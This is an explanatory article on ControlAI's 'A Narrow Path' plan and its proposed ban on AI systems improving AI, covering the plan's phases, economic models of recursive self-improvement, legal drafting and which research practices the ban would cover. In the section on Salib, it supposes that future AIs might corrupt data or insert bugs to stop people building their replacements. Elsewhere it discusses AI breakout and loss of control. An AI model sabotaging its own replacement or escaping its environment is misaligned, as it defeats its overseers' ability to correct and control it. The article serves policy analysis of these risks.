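# ControlAI's "A Narrow Path" and its ban on AI systems that improve AI

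## What is A Narrow Path, and what is it meant to achieve?

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans across a general range of tasks) for at least 20 years. ControlAI, a campaign group based in the UK according to Longterm Wiki, published the plan in October 2024. It combines national prohibitions, a licensing system for the most powerful AI models, a treaty and new international institutions, and it ends with a research programme for powerful AI that people can control. Its prohibition on AI systems that improve other AI systems drew objections from the start.

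### The authors and their earlier proposals

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its executive director. The group's slogan is "Fighting to keep humanity in control". The notes to a London Futurists podcast episode with Miotti, *A narrow path to a good future with AI*, list deepfakes, foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and the scaling-up of AI among the things the group wants to control. Miotti and two forum users, davekasten and Tolga, announced the plan in *A Narrow Path* (2024), posted on 7 October 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The post contained an executive summary, and the full text was on a separate website. They wrote that they had made the plan because they had found no other that tried to deal with the whole problem. David Wood, a futurist who chaired a public discussion of the plan that November, names Miotti as its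 lead author on his blog, dw2.

Miotti had already proposed many of the plan's mechanisms in two papers a year earlier. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, asked the governments gathering for the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain, to put the most advanced AI research into a single multinational consortium and to cap the computing power that anyone else could use to train a model. Below the cap, companies would have to show that a risky system was safe before they built it. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, then proposed the cap as a treaty, under which signatories would prohibit AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24, and review both limits every year.

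Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. Miotti described 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros, as around the size of ChatGPT. A data centre that performs 10^17 operations per second would need to run continuously for about 116 days to reach that total.

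The cap is set on compute, which can be counted, because there is not yet a way to measure intelligence. The draft treaty called its thresholds imperfect proxies and said that dangerous systems were expected to need fewer operations as algorithms improved. By 2024 this weakness had become central to Miotti's thinking. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024), a podcast interview released later in October, he gave two examples. Researchers had learned to divide a fixed compute budget better between model size and data, which produced much stronger models. OpenAI's newest model did more of its computing while answering a question, which a count of training operations does not include. A plan that relied on compute thresholds alone would miss both kinds of progress. *A Narrow Path* therefore keeps limits on compute but adds rules about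 what AI systems can do.

### The premise and the question

A Narrow Path assumes that AI poses a risk of extinction and asks what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years and lead to a stable world, with countries coordinating the response rather than one country imposing it. A reader who rejects the assumption will find little reason to accept the measures, because only a danger of that size would justify the burdens they impose.

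The assumption is that superintelligence could end human life and that nobody knows how to control it. On control, Miotti argues that developers can predict that a model trained with ten times the compute will be better overall, but not which abilities it will have, and they sometimes discover new ones long after release. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main method for making chatbots behave, rewards a model for answers that people like, but reveals little about how the model works inside or what it would do in unfamiliar circumstances. Miotti adds that a company that solved the problem could not make its competitors adopt the solution, so a political solution would still be needed. Developers have conceded part of this. In *Taking control*, Miotti cited a 2023 acknowledgment by Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, that it did not know what safeguards its most advanced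 category of system would require.

The evidence for the first part is different and consists largely of warnings, including the 2023 statement in which leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. These warnings show that people who know the technology well take the danger seriously, but not how likely extinction is. The authors' own statements also vary in strength. A Narrow Path says in its executive summary that success in building superintelligence "would risk our extinction as a species", while Miotti told the interviewer that extinction was the default outcome. A government could accept the weaker claim and still think a 20-year prohibition would sacrifice too much.

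Definitions of superintelligence also vary. Miotti's working definition is AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, though he adds that it might be smarter than all humans combined. The 2023 draft treaty distinguished superintelligence from artificial general intelligence, which matches human performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. A system that beats every human at only one thing is neither. The example in the interview was AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The definition matters because a rule against AI that outperforms ordinary people at general work would start restricting developers much sooner than a rule against AI that outperforms humanity as a whole. The plan's rules are set at the lower threshold.

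The usual account of how AI would cross that line involves recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. Salib (2026), in *AI will not want to self improve*, describes the standard argument that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability is useful for almost any goal, and that each improved system would do the same until the result was beyond human control. Salib doubts that AIs would have this motive. The plan does not depend on it, because the loop that worries Miotti can also occur when a company's engineers use each model to build its successor. Salib also points out that people might build a dangerous superintelligence without help from AI, which is one reason a plan like this one needs more than a ban on self-improvement.

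In the interview Miotti defended an estimate that superintelligence might arrive within three to 15 years, or between 2027 and 2039. He based the near end on a recent blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The far end allows for a slowdown in which making models larger stops helping but algorithms continue to improve. He did not rely heavily on either number, arguing that governments are slow and would be unprepared even at the later date.

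The 20-year figure has a similar status. Miotti called it a forcing function, because a definite period makes planners ask whether each set of measures would keep superintelligence from appearing for that long, while a vaguer aim would let through measures that help only a little. He chose 20 years because founding institutions and a new science takes time, and planners habitually underestimate how much. Some people he knew thought the period too short and others too long. He did not calculate the figure, and the executive summary promises the result only "with correct execution". The plan would not halt all AI development during the period. Miotti expected that, even without superintelligence, automation would transform work and education within five to ten years.

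Miotti argued that countries need to coordinate because, if they do not agree to refrain from building superintelligence, one of them will have to force the others, and forcing a nuclear power risks nuclear war. His interviewer, Gus Docker, raised the worry that a system able to stop everyone on earth from building something would be authoritarian. Miotti replied that people already live under such prohibitions, since nobody may build a nuclear or biological weapon at home, and that letting dangerous AI spread would require far more intrusive surveillance later. That reply is persuasive only to the extent that a regulator can detect superintelligence projects as it detects weapons programmes, by watching a few large facilities.

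### Three phases

The authors divide the work into phases, each with a single goal.

Phase 0, Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately, including the prohibitions. Its goal is to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.

Competition between states, or secret development by a government or a private group, could undermine the Phase 0 measures. To prevent this, A Narrow Path proposes international institutions in Phase 1, Stability, including an oversight commission modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a joint research project called GUARD, whose benefits participating countries would share.

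Phase 2, Flourishing, aims to build what A Narrow Path calls transformative AI, systems that could automate a great deal of work and science while remaining tools under human control. According to the paper, this requires a science of intelligence and a way to measure it. Miotti compares the field today to the study of heat before thermometers, when people could tell hot from cold but had no temperature scale.

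Phase 0 is blunt because researchers do not yet have the measure of intelligence that the last phase is meant to produce. If they had one, and knew the point at which a system becomes able to overpower people, a regulator could set a limit some distance below that point, as engineers do with the load on a bridge, and leave everything else alone. Phase 0 instead relies on substitutes, such as compute and a list of forbidden abilities.

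Wood's *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), a blog post that followed the November discussion, sorts proposals into four groups: urging every developer to be careful, allowing only one organisation in the world to work towards superintelligence, prohibiting the particular steps that might lead to it, and pausing all significant improvement in AI. It uses Phase 0 as its example of the third. The plan also partly resembles the second group, because GUARD, a single shared institution, would do research too risky for private companies, although it would aim for transformative AI and not superintelligence.

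### Conditions and policies

Phase 0 starts from four safety conditions:

- no AIs improving AIs;
- no AIs able to break out of the computing environment in which their operators have placed them;
- no unbounded AIs, meaning systems whose abilities nobody can reliably predict and limit in advance;
- a limit on the general intelligence of AI systems, so that they cannot reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

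The fourth condition addresses superintelligence directly, and the others keep that condition from being undermined. A developer might keep a system below the limit today, but the limit would soon be ineffective if the system could improve itself or leave the place where the limit applied. Miotti compares this to a prisoner who can open the cell door. The condition on unbounded AI has a related purpose, because a regulator cannot rely on any limit if the developer does not know what the system can do. Miotti says the conditions are meant not to depend on current methods, so they should still make sense if progress came from some technique other than training ever larger models.

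In A Narrow Path, a condition is a state of the world, while a policy is a rule that someone must write, apply and enforce. A country with no law on breakout therefore meets the second condition for as long as nobody builds a system capable of it. A country with an excellent law still fails the condition if a laboratory has such a system but conceals it or never tests for the ability.

The six policies of Phase 0 are meant to bring about these conditions. Wood's post gives four of them by their headline titles. The other two are a prohibition on developing superintelligence and an international treaty.

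| Policy | Condition it mainly serves |
|---|---|
| Prohibit the development of superintelligence | The limit on general intelligence |
| Prohibit AIs capable of breaking out of their environment | No AIs able to break out |
| Prohibit the development and use of AIs that improve other AIs at machine speed | No AIs improving AIs |
| Allow deployment only with a valid safety justification (a documented argument that the system stays within stated limits) | No unbounded AIs |
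| License training, computing facilities and applications, and restrict general intelligence | The limit on general intelligence |
| Conclude an international treaty | All four, across borders |

Wood also lists monitoring and enforcement, without which none of the rows would amount to more than a declaration.

Separating the conditions from the policies makes it easier to see what a critic is attacking. Someone may accept that AIs should not improve AIs but think the corresponding law unworkable, or think the law workable but the condition unnecessary. When a forum reader complained that the first condition was too burdensome, the authors replied that the policy applies only to "found systems", their term for software produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by people. This limit makes the rule less burdensome, but it also makes the rule narrower than the condition it serves,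 so its success depends on whether the software it leaves out is as harmless as the authors believe.

ControlAI has since blurred the distinction between conditions and prohibitions for a political audience. Its brief for lawmakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, turns the four conditions into four prohibitions that a national regulator would enforce, and the limit on general intelligence becomes a flat ban on superintelligent AI. Legislators can vote for a prohibition more readily than for a condition, but to enforce the prohibitions faithfully, the regulator would still have to find out whether the conditions hold.

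## What does the ban on AIs improving AIs forbid, and why?

"A Narrow Path" sets four safety conditions, the first of which is that no AI may have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". A forum user quoted this wording and several of the plan's examples in a critique dated 6 October 2024, the day before the announcement. The title of the corresponding policy adds "at machine speed". To apply either version, a developer has to know which software counts as an AI and how much help counts as major.

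### Which software the rule covers

"A Narrow Path" limits the ban to found systems. Instead of writing such a system line by line, developers set up a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and let an optimization procedure change those numbers until the network performs well. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that such systems, including ChatGPT, are grown instead of designed, and he considers them the most dangerous kind.

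Miotti wants to stop grown AIs from improving other grown AIs, so the rule does not apply if people wrote either program.

| What does the improving | What it improves | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten code | Handwritten code | Allowed |
| Handwritten code | A found system | Allowed, since this is how engineers normally train AI |
| A found system | Handwritten code | Allowed, but doubtful if the code then trains an AI |
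| A found system | Itself or another found system | Forbidden if its role is major |

Without this restriction, the ban would be far too broad, covering even compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. Compilers improve other software automatically and faster than anyone could follow, but programmers have relied on them for decades without coming any closer to superintelligence that way.

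The definition does not settle the case in the third row of the table. A language model usually contributes to its successor by writing code that trains the successor. A company could argue that its model had improved only a piece of ordinary software. If a court accepted that argument, the ban would forbid almost nothing, because a developer could route every contribution through a script. The ban must therefore be meant to cover help that passes through code, so its scope depends on the meaning of the word "major".

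### How much help is too much

"A Narrow Path" would permit an AI that writes trivial functions, and it would let GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, correct typing errors. It would forbid a language model from training itself by optimizing its own parameters (the adjustable numbers). Miotti gives GPT-4 helping considerably with the development of GPT-5 as a clear example of what the ban forbids. He would allow an AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development.

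Miotti's interviewer asked about a researcher at OpenAI who uses code generated by a language model to improve the company's systems. Miotti did not say whether the ban would cover this. He said that such help lies on a spectrum, that the danger grows as people delegate more of the work to a machine they do not understand, and that courts would settle the edge cases. The rule was therefore hardest to apply to a way of working that was already common in 2024.

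Neither the quoted condition nor Miotti's explanation says that a violation must be intentional. He expects companies to have procedures that prevent AIs from improving AIs and to teach employees that it is dangerous, which suggests that a careless company could break the rule without meaning to. Whether the improvement is direct does seem to matter, because Miotti excluded the use of AI to design computer chips from the ban, even though better chips let developers train better AI.

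The phrase "machine speed" is harder to interpret. It could be part of what defines the offence, or it could only describe the danger. Under the first reading, a laboratory could let an AI propose every change to its next model, as long as people took the time to approve each one. The second reading would make this illegal. The GPT-4 example favours the second, stricter reading, because OpenAI's engineers would still have been running the GPT-5 project at a human pace. The interpretation matters for the proposal in *Self-Improving AI* (2025), which asks developers to train AI specifically for research collaboration, including helping people decide which problems to work on. People would remain involved throughout, but the AI would plainly have a major role.

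### Two reasons for the ban

*A Narrow Path* proposes the ban partly to prevent an intelligence explosion that nobody foresees or can manage. It therefore aims to keep the loop in which AIs improve AIs slow enough for people to supervise. Some developers accept part of this argument. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark concede that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

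The other reason for the ban is that a determined actor could use AI to get past the plan's other limits. Miotti therefore calls the ban necessary for any safety regime.

A compute cap shows how this could happen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a developer under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP could achieve after one year what had previously taken 3 × 10^24, and after five years what had previously taken 243 times the cap. The yearly review in Miotti's 2023 draft treaty could cope by lowering the cap to a third each time. But if AI assistance tripled the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, a developer under the same cap could achieve by the next review what had previously taken 27 times the cap.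 An increase that large is possible, but most forecasters don't expect it. The paper cites a 2025 survey on a related measure, the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Experts gave a median 20% chance that this growth would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%.

Some evidence suggests that a cap might hold better than this. Cunningham and colleagues report research showing that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured very large training runs. In an extreme version of that pattern, new algorithms help only developers with enough computing power to use them, so under a cap, further discoveries would eventually add nothing. A compute cap would then stop recursive self-improvement without a separate ban. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because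 their companies kept making the runs larger. Under a cap, the same researchers would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well within it, and to use AI in the search. Evidence from a period without caps cannot show how much they would find, and that uncertainty is a fair argument for having both rules.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The speed argument depends on how strongly better AI accelerates further AI progress. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues show why it might not. Better AI makes research more productive, but each discovery can make the next one harder to find. The first effect must outweigh the second for AI progress to keep speeding up without more researchers or computing power, which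 they call self-sustaining acceleration.

Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. This means that when algorithms become 1% more efficient, 1% more research effort is just enough to offset the added difficulty of improving them further.

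For AI ability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Past models suggest that the last quantity is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 of a point to the index. If that gain makes research 1% more productive, each improvement is enough to produce the next. For this to happen, a whole point must make research about 15% more productive, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is roughly 1.

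Nobody has measured the middle quantity properly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from reported gains. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely an overestimate, which would make the true return even lower.

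The conclusion that the loop cannot yet sustain itself is plausible, but it depends heavily on the inputs. The paper's 9% is an average, and its authors believe the return is rising. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent return would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. If the real gain over those points was only twofold, the return would be back at 9%. The return to research is uncertain too. The same paper lists a 2026 estimate that algorithms, counting every stage of development, improve tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving the growth of research effort unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%. Research effort has probably grown faster as well, which would raise the threshold again by an amount that outsiders cannot calculate. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call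 the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

A less reassuring estimate came earlier, in a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought. They found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. They concluded that the loop would probably be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more computing power. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Eth and Davidson describe a stage when AI does all of the research, while the 9% comes from a period when it mainly helped engineers. A ban would have to take effect before that later stage to be of much use.

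If Cunningham and colleagues are right, the danger of a sudden explosion is less immediate than the case for the ban implies, while the ban would hinder research at once. A legislator could reasonably prefer a ban that starts when the measured return approaches the threshold. For that to work, companies would have to publish figures they now keep private, such as how much of their research budget they spend on running AI models.

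The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration also differs from the standard in "A Narrow Path", which is whether people can keep up. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others, causing growth spurts that later stall. A year-long spurt could end without an intelligence explosion and still leave regulators several model generations behind. Cunningham and colleagues also expect an early acceleration to favour work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, over broader abilities. That would make general superintelligence a less likely result, though progress on narrow tasks might produce methods that help with everything else.

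In their model, the ban would cut the link from AI ability to better algorithms, but human researchers would still improve AI, and better AI would still earn revenue that pays for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues treat this revenue loop as a separate route to acceleration, which the plan would have to block with its limits on compute.

### Whether AIs would improve themselves

In a paper dated May 2024, five months before the plan, the law professor Salib questioned whether an AI would choose to improve itself. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

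His argument applies the standard case for AI risk to AIs themselves. People have reason to fear a more capable system whose goals differ from theirs, and so does a less capable AI, because a stronger successor could take its resources or destroy it. Suppose an AI built to make paper clips creates a stronger one with the same goal. If each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the original has created a competitor. It could try to avoid this by giving both systems a shared score, but the successor might still learn a different goal from that score. If the original had come to value bending metal and the successor valued casting metal, the original would gain nothing from the successor's work.

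Salib supports this last step with an experiment. Researchers trained an AI in a virtual environment to open locked chests and rewarded it only for opening them. Opening a chest used up a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were worthless. It had learned a goal that resembled the intended one but was different. Salib expects the same thing to happen when one AI trains another. Since an AI cannot read its own learned goals any better than people can, it could not reliably pass them on.

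An AI's behaviour also depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning a successor, which means making the successor's goals reliably match its own. Salib considers all six possible orders and argues that the abilities will most likely arrive in this order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand the threat from a more intelligent machine, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

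Joshua Gans had reached a related conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In his economic model, an AI that switches on a more powerful AI has a control problem of its own. However, the AI will still activate AIs that specialise in research, because these do not accumulate power directly and it can withhold resources from them. Salib thinks Gans relies on debatable assumptions, including that an AI could not solve alignment.

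If Salib is right, AIs are less likely to start the loop on their own, and a ban aimed only at that possibility would be a poor use of a regulator's time. But the plan's ban also covers people who use AIs to improve AIs, which Salib excludes from his argument. In a footnote, he calls it a serious danger that people might build narrow systems with no awareness of their situation and use them to improve AI. His warning supports the case for a rule that restrains companies.

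Events since 2024 do not show the reluctance Salib describes. Anthropic's engineers report productivity gains, which suggests that models help build their successors when people ask them to. Today's models may lack the stable goals his argument assumes, or they may not have reached the level at which he expects it to apply. If future systems do fit his description, using them for AI research would carry a further risk, because Salib suggests they might corrupt data or insert bugs to prevent people from building their replacements.

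### The dispute over "major"

The forum user who quoted the rule thought the plan's conditions on breakout and unbounded AI were reasonable, and perhaps its limit on general intelligence too. But the user found the ban on AIs improving AIs extreme and likely to put policymakers off the rest of the plan. The user held this view only "semi-weakly" and thought there might be a strong counterargument.

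The critic's main complaint was that no workable line separates major help from minor help. One example was a short function that automatically tries out different training settings. The critic would call the function trivial, but its whole purpose is to produce a better model. Another was a programmer who lets an assistant draft each new function and then edits the draft. The programmer could have written the code alone, only more slowly, and the rule doesn't specify how much time the assistant must save for its help to count as major. The critic concluded that the line would be either far too restrictive to implement or far too weak to be useful.

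Courts often apply vague words such as "reasonable" and "substantial", as Miotti expects them to do here, but small contributions that add up are harder to judge. An assistant might write a thousand trivial functions that together make up most of the software that trains the next model. The company would have done nothing wrong if courts judged each function separately, but it would have broken the law if they judged the whole project, even though no employee could have recognised any single act as forbidden. The examples of typing errors and self-training are too far apart to show which approach "A Narrow Path" takes.

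The critic also thought that the ban would add little protection, because the other three conditions already deal with many of the dangers. The remaining dangers are an accidental explosion of ability and hostile actors who use AI to work faster. The critic said the likelihood of an accidental explosion is disputed, and the estimates above support this. The critic also asserted that other measures would work better against hostile actors, but didn't say which. The compute cap gives a reason to doubt this, because AI-assisted research could erode the cap faster than a regulator revises it. A direct limit on general intelligence would not erode in the same way, but it requires a measure of intelligence that "A Narrow Path" says does not exist.

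The critic's last objection was that laboratories would resist the rule because it hinders research, their primary function. They probably would, but this is a weaker argument against the rule, since *A Narrow Path* is meant to slow this kind of research. The ban therefore needs more political support than the other conditions. The critic preferred a less demanding plan built around control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if a model tried to defeat them.

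The authors replied that the definition of found systems confined the measure to a very small subset of AI activities. The exchange ended with the critic asking whether the definition didn't include nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, since developers find the weights of these systems by optimization. If it did, the critic said, the rule was still fairly onerous.

The rejoinder is right about the definition but overstates the burden on the public. ChatGPT is a found system, but a person who uses it to write a letter or check a tax return is not improving another found system, so the ban doesn't apply to them. The burden falls on the companies that build such models. The definition offers them almost no relief, because both their products and the assistants they use to make them are found systems. The authors' answer addressed which software the rule covers, but the critic's main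 complaint was about how much AI help it permits.

That complaint still stands. One way to address it would be to define a major role by its effect, such as how much an AI increases a research team's output, and to apply the test to a whole project instead of each piece of code. The test would depend on how AI ability affects research effort, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence about that.

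## When would the ban apply, and what would it stop today?

The ban on AIs improving AIs would apply from the day a country enacted it. Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* consists of measures that countries "should implement immediately", and neither the policy's title nor its safety condition specifies a level of ability that AI must reach first. A company would have to comply even if its models were far too weak to endanger anyone.

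Other proposals would restrict AI research only after it passed some milestone. The choice between the two designs affects how much ordinary work the law would cover and whether a regulator could enforce it with today's measurements.

### A rule in force from the first day

Because the ban would be a standing rule on conduct, a regulator enforcing it would need to find out whether one found system had a major role in building another, but not whether either was dangerous. This is a considerable advantage while researchers disagree about how to measure the danger.

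A standing rule is also better protected against sudden progress than one that takes effect at a milestone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a separate treaty proposal with a similar restriction on AI research, which would last for decades. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. If a regulator had set a milestone one year's progress short of the danger, a single discovery of that size would carry developers past both.

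The rule's drawback is that it also bans harmless work. As worded, it has no exemption for small models, so a student who used one weak language model to train another would violate it. The treaty proposal has the same problem. It expresses hope that its research restriction would do negligible damage outside AI, but concedes that the restriction might have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

ControlAI has kept the standing ban in its later work. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, its plan for persuading lawmakers country by country, lists a prohibition on automated AI research among the policies a country could adopt immediately. The most precise version is the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, ControlAI's draft law for the UK. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it in Parliament, as Out-Law News reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

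The bill's ban on automated AI research and development would apply once the Secretary of State made regulations, and no AI system would have to reach a particular score first. Section 14 makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities that count as an "ASI precursor accelerant", meaning a scientific or technological objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely. Section 6 requires the Secretary of State to specify automated AI research and development as one of these objectives in regulations. It sets no deadline, so the Secretary of State could delay the offence but could not lawfully refuse to create it.

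Because the ban targets an objective, a company that tried to build an automated researcher and failed would still have committed the offence. Prosecutors would need evidence of what the company was trying to do, which is often easier to get than a measurement of what its models can do, because companies announce their goals to investors.

### A rule that waits for a milestone

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes the opposite design. The government would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. If a developer exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, building new applications, or making automated research safer.

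This design does not affect ordinary work, which falls below the thresholds. Above them, a company still has a profitable use for its resources, so it has less reason to resist than under a flat prohibition. But IFP relies on incentives, and a developer that valued its next model more than the incentive could continue. AI research may become most valuable to a company at the same time as it becomes dangerous.

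The larger difficulty is measuring whether a milestone has been reached. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The framework would require companies to evaluate their progress towards recursive self-improvement and explain publicly how they track it. Khan objects that there are no agreed methods for this evaluation. OpenAI proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for testing AI models, develop them later with the companies whose models it would assess. Until then, Khan argues, a duty to monitor self-improvement "cannot bind anyone".

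Khan's paper critiques one proposal and does not survey the research on evaluation. But OpenAI would be unlikely to ask an agency to invent a method if a satisfactory one existed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to develop risk thresholds, also reports no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The institute has an interest in emphasising this gap because it has offered to fill it, though it is hard to name a threshold that both governments and companies have accepted. The institute expects self-improvement to come through many small gains that compound, so legislators would have no obvious event to write into a law.

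A milestone rule enacted now therefore could not take effect. Khan describes a similar hazard in OpenAI's framework, which would have Congress override state AI laws. If Congress did this before the federal methods existed, working state laws would disappear with nothing to replace them.

The standing ban only partly avoids this problem, because "major" is also a quantity, though it measures how much an AI contributed rather than how dangerous the AI is. Khan draws a comparison with a US law on reporting cyber incidents. Congress passed the law in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies had to report. A ban on major roles might take as long to define. Until then, companies would have a duty with uncertain limits, whereas under a milestone rule they would have no duty at all. Which is worse depends on how soon one expects the danger.

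### Exempting work that people approve

In 2024, a group of international scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, suggested a narrower red line that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). Like ControlAI's ban, this rule would apply at once, but it would let an AI do much of the work as long as people approve it.

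ControlAI's bill is closer to this red line than to the 2024 plan. It covers AI systems that carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". An AI has material autonomy only if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved these before each material stage of the work.

The second test depends on when a person approves the design. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, a system that writes and runs code over many steps, to make a training program faster. If the agent proposes a design and the engineer approves it before the agent starts, the agent lacks material autonomy. If the agent chooses the design, writes the code and then submits it for review, the engineer's approval comes too late. The second procedure is a natural way to use such agents, since people delegate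 tasks to avoid planning each step.

The first procedure can also become a formality. Clymer and colleagues warn that the criteria for meaningful approval are unsettled, and the bill illustrates the problem. Under section 5, which covers dangerous skills such as hacking, a system can still count as independent if human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory". Section 6, on automated research, has no such provision. A company might comply by having an engineer click "approve" fifty times a day with little scrutiny. A court could decide that this is not approval, but extending section 5's wording to section 6 would strengthen the draft.

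### Nine activities under the ban

No regulator has applied the 2024 ban, so any verdict is an interpretation of its wording and of its authors' explanations.

| Activity | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion: an assistant suggests the next few words or lines | Allowed | AI may write "trivial functions" and correct typing errors |
| Automated hyperparameter search: a program tries many training settings and keeps the best | Allowed, unless a trained model directs the search | "Found systems" excludes programs that people wrote |
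| Neural architecture search: a program tries many network designs and keeps the best | Unclear; it depends on the search method | "Found systems" |
| Training a model on another model's outputs | Unclear | "A major role" |
| Using one model's scores as the training signal for another | Forbidden on a literal reading | "A major role" and "at machine speed" |
| Coding agents that write training code | Forbidden if they write much of it | "A major role in the research or development" |
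| Agents that run research projects | Forbidden | "A major role in the research" |
| AI that tests another model for dangerous behaviour | Unclear | "Improving AIs" |
| AI that helps to design computer chips | Allowed | Miotti excluded it in an interview |

Restricting the ban to found systems has an odd consequence for architecture search. One method trains a neural network to propose designs and rewards it when a design performs well. The ban applies because that network is a found system with a major role in building another. A different method uses a handwritten program that keeps the best designs and varies them at random. The ban does not apply to this method, although both might arrive at the same network. ControlAI could reasonably answer that a trained network could improve along with the rest of AI, whereas the handwritten program will search no better next year. Only the trained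 network could therefore become part of the loop that concerns ControlAI, in which AI keeps improving AI.

Training on another model's outputs is harder to classify. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large model's answers to many questions. One could compare the large model to a textbook, because people choose the questions and a handwritten program adjusts the small model's parameters. But most of what the small model can do came from the large one, which sounds like a major role. The small model usually ends up weaker than the large one, so imitation alone cannot start a loop in which each model helps build a stronger one. A model that writes and checks exercises for a more powerful successor could contribute to such a loop. The ban's wording does not distinguish between these uses.

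The ban would be most disruptive in its effect on scoring, a practice older than the plan. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people cannot rate every answer a chatbot produces during training, so developers train a second network on a sample of human ratings and use it to score the rest. This second network is a found system, and its scores determine how the chatbot's parameters change, far faster than a person could follow. Taken literally, the ban would forbid this way of training chatbots. A lenient regulator could say that the second network only passes on human judgement, but that defence is weaker when the scoring model applies a written set of principles and nobody rates the answers.

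Safety testing raises a similar problem. If an AI finds a flaw in another model and engineers train the flaw away, the AI has helped to improve that model, but it may not have made it more capable, which is the kind of improvement the authors fear. The 2024 wording does not settle whether such help counts. The bill goes further by listing the design of evaluation methods and the testing of AI systems among the research activities it covers. An AI that did this work autonomously could put its developer in breach even if the only purpose was to make another system safer.

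The two agent cases are the clearest because they match Miotti's GPT-4 example. Human supervision would not excuse them under the 2024 wording, but prior approval could under the bill. But the bill is stricter about chips, because it covers the autonomous design of hardware intended mainly for AI.

### How much AI research companies say they automate

The companies' own figures suggest that the forbidden cases have become common. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share does not show who decided what to write, and it covers the company's code in general, some of which may have nothing to do with training models.

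In October 2024, the month ControlAI published the plan, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. This was much higher than Anthropic's share at about the same time. The companies may have counted differently, and a tool that completes lines as an engineer types can generate a large share of the characters while making few decisions. Neither number is a reliable guide to how major the AI's role was.

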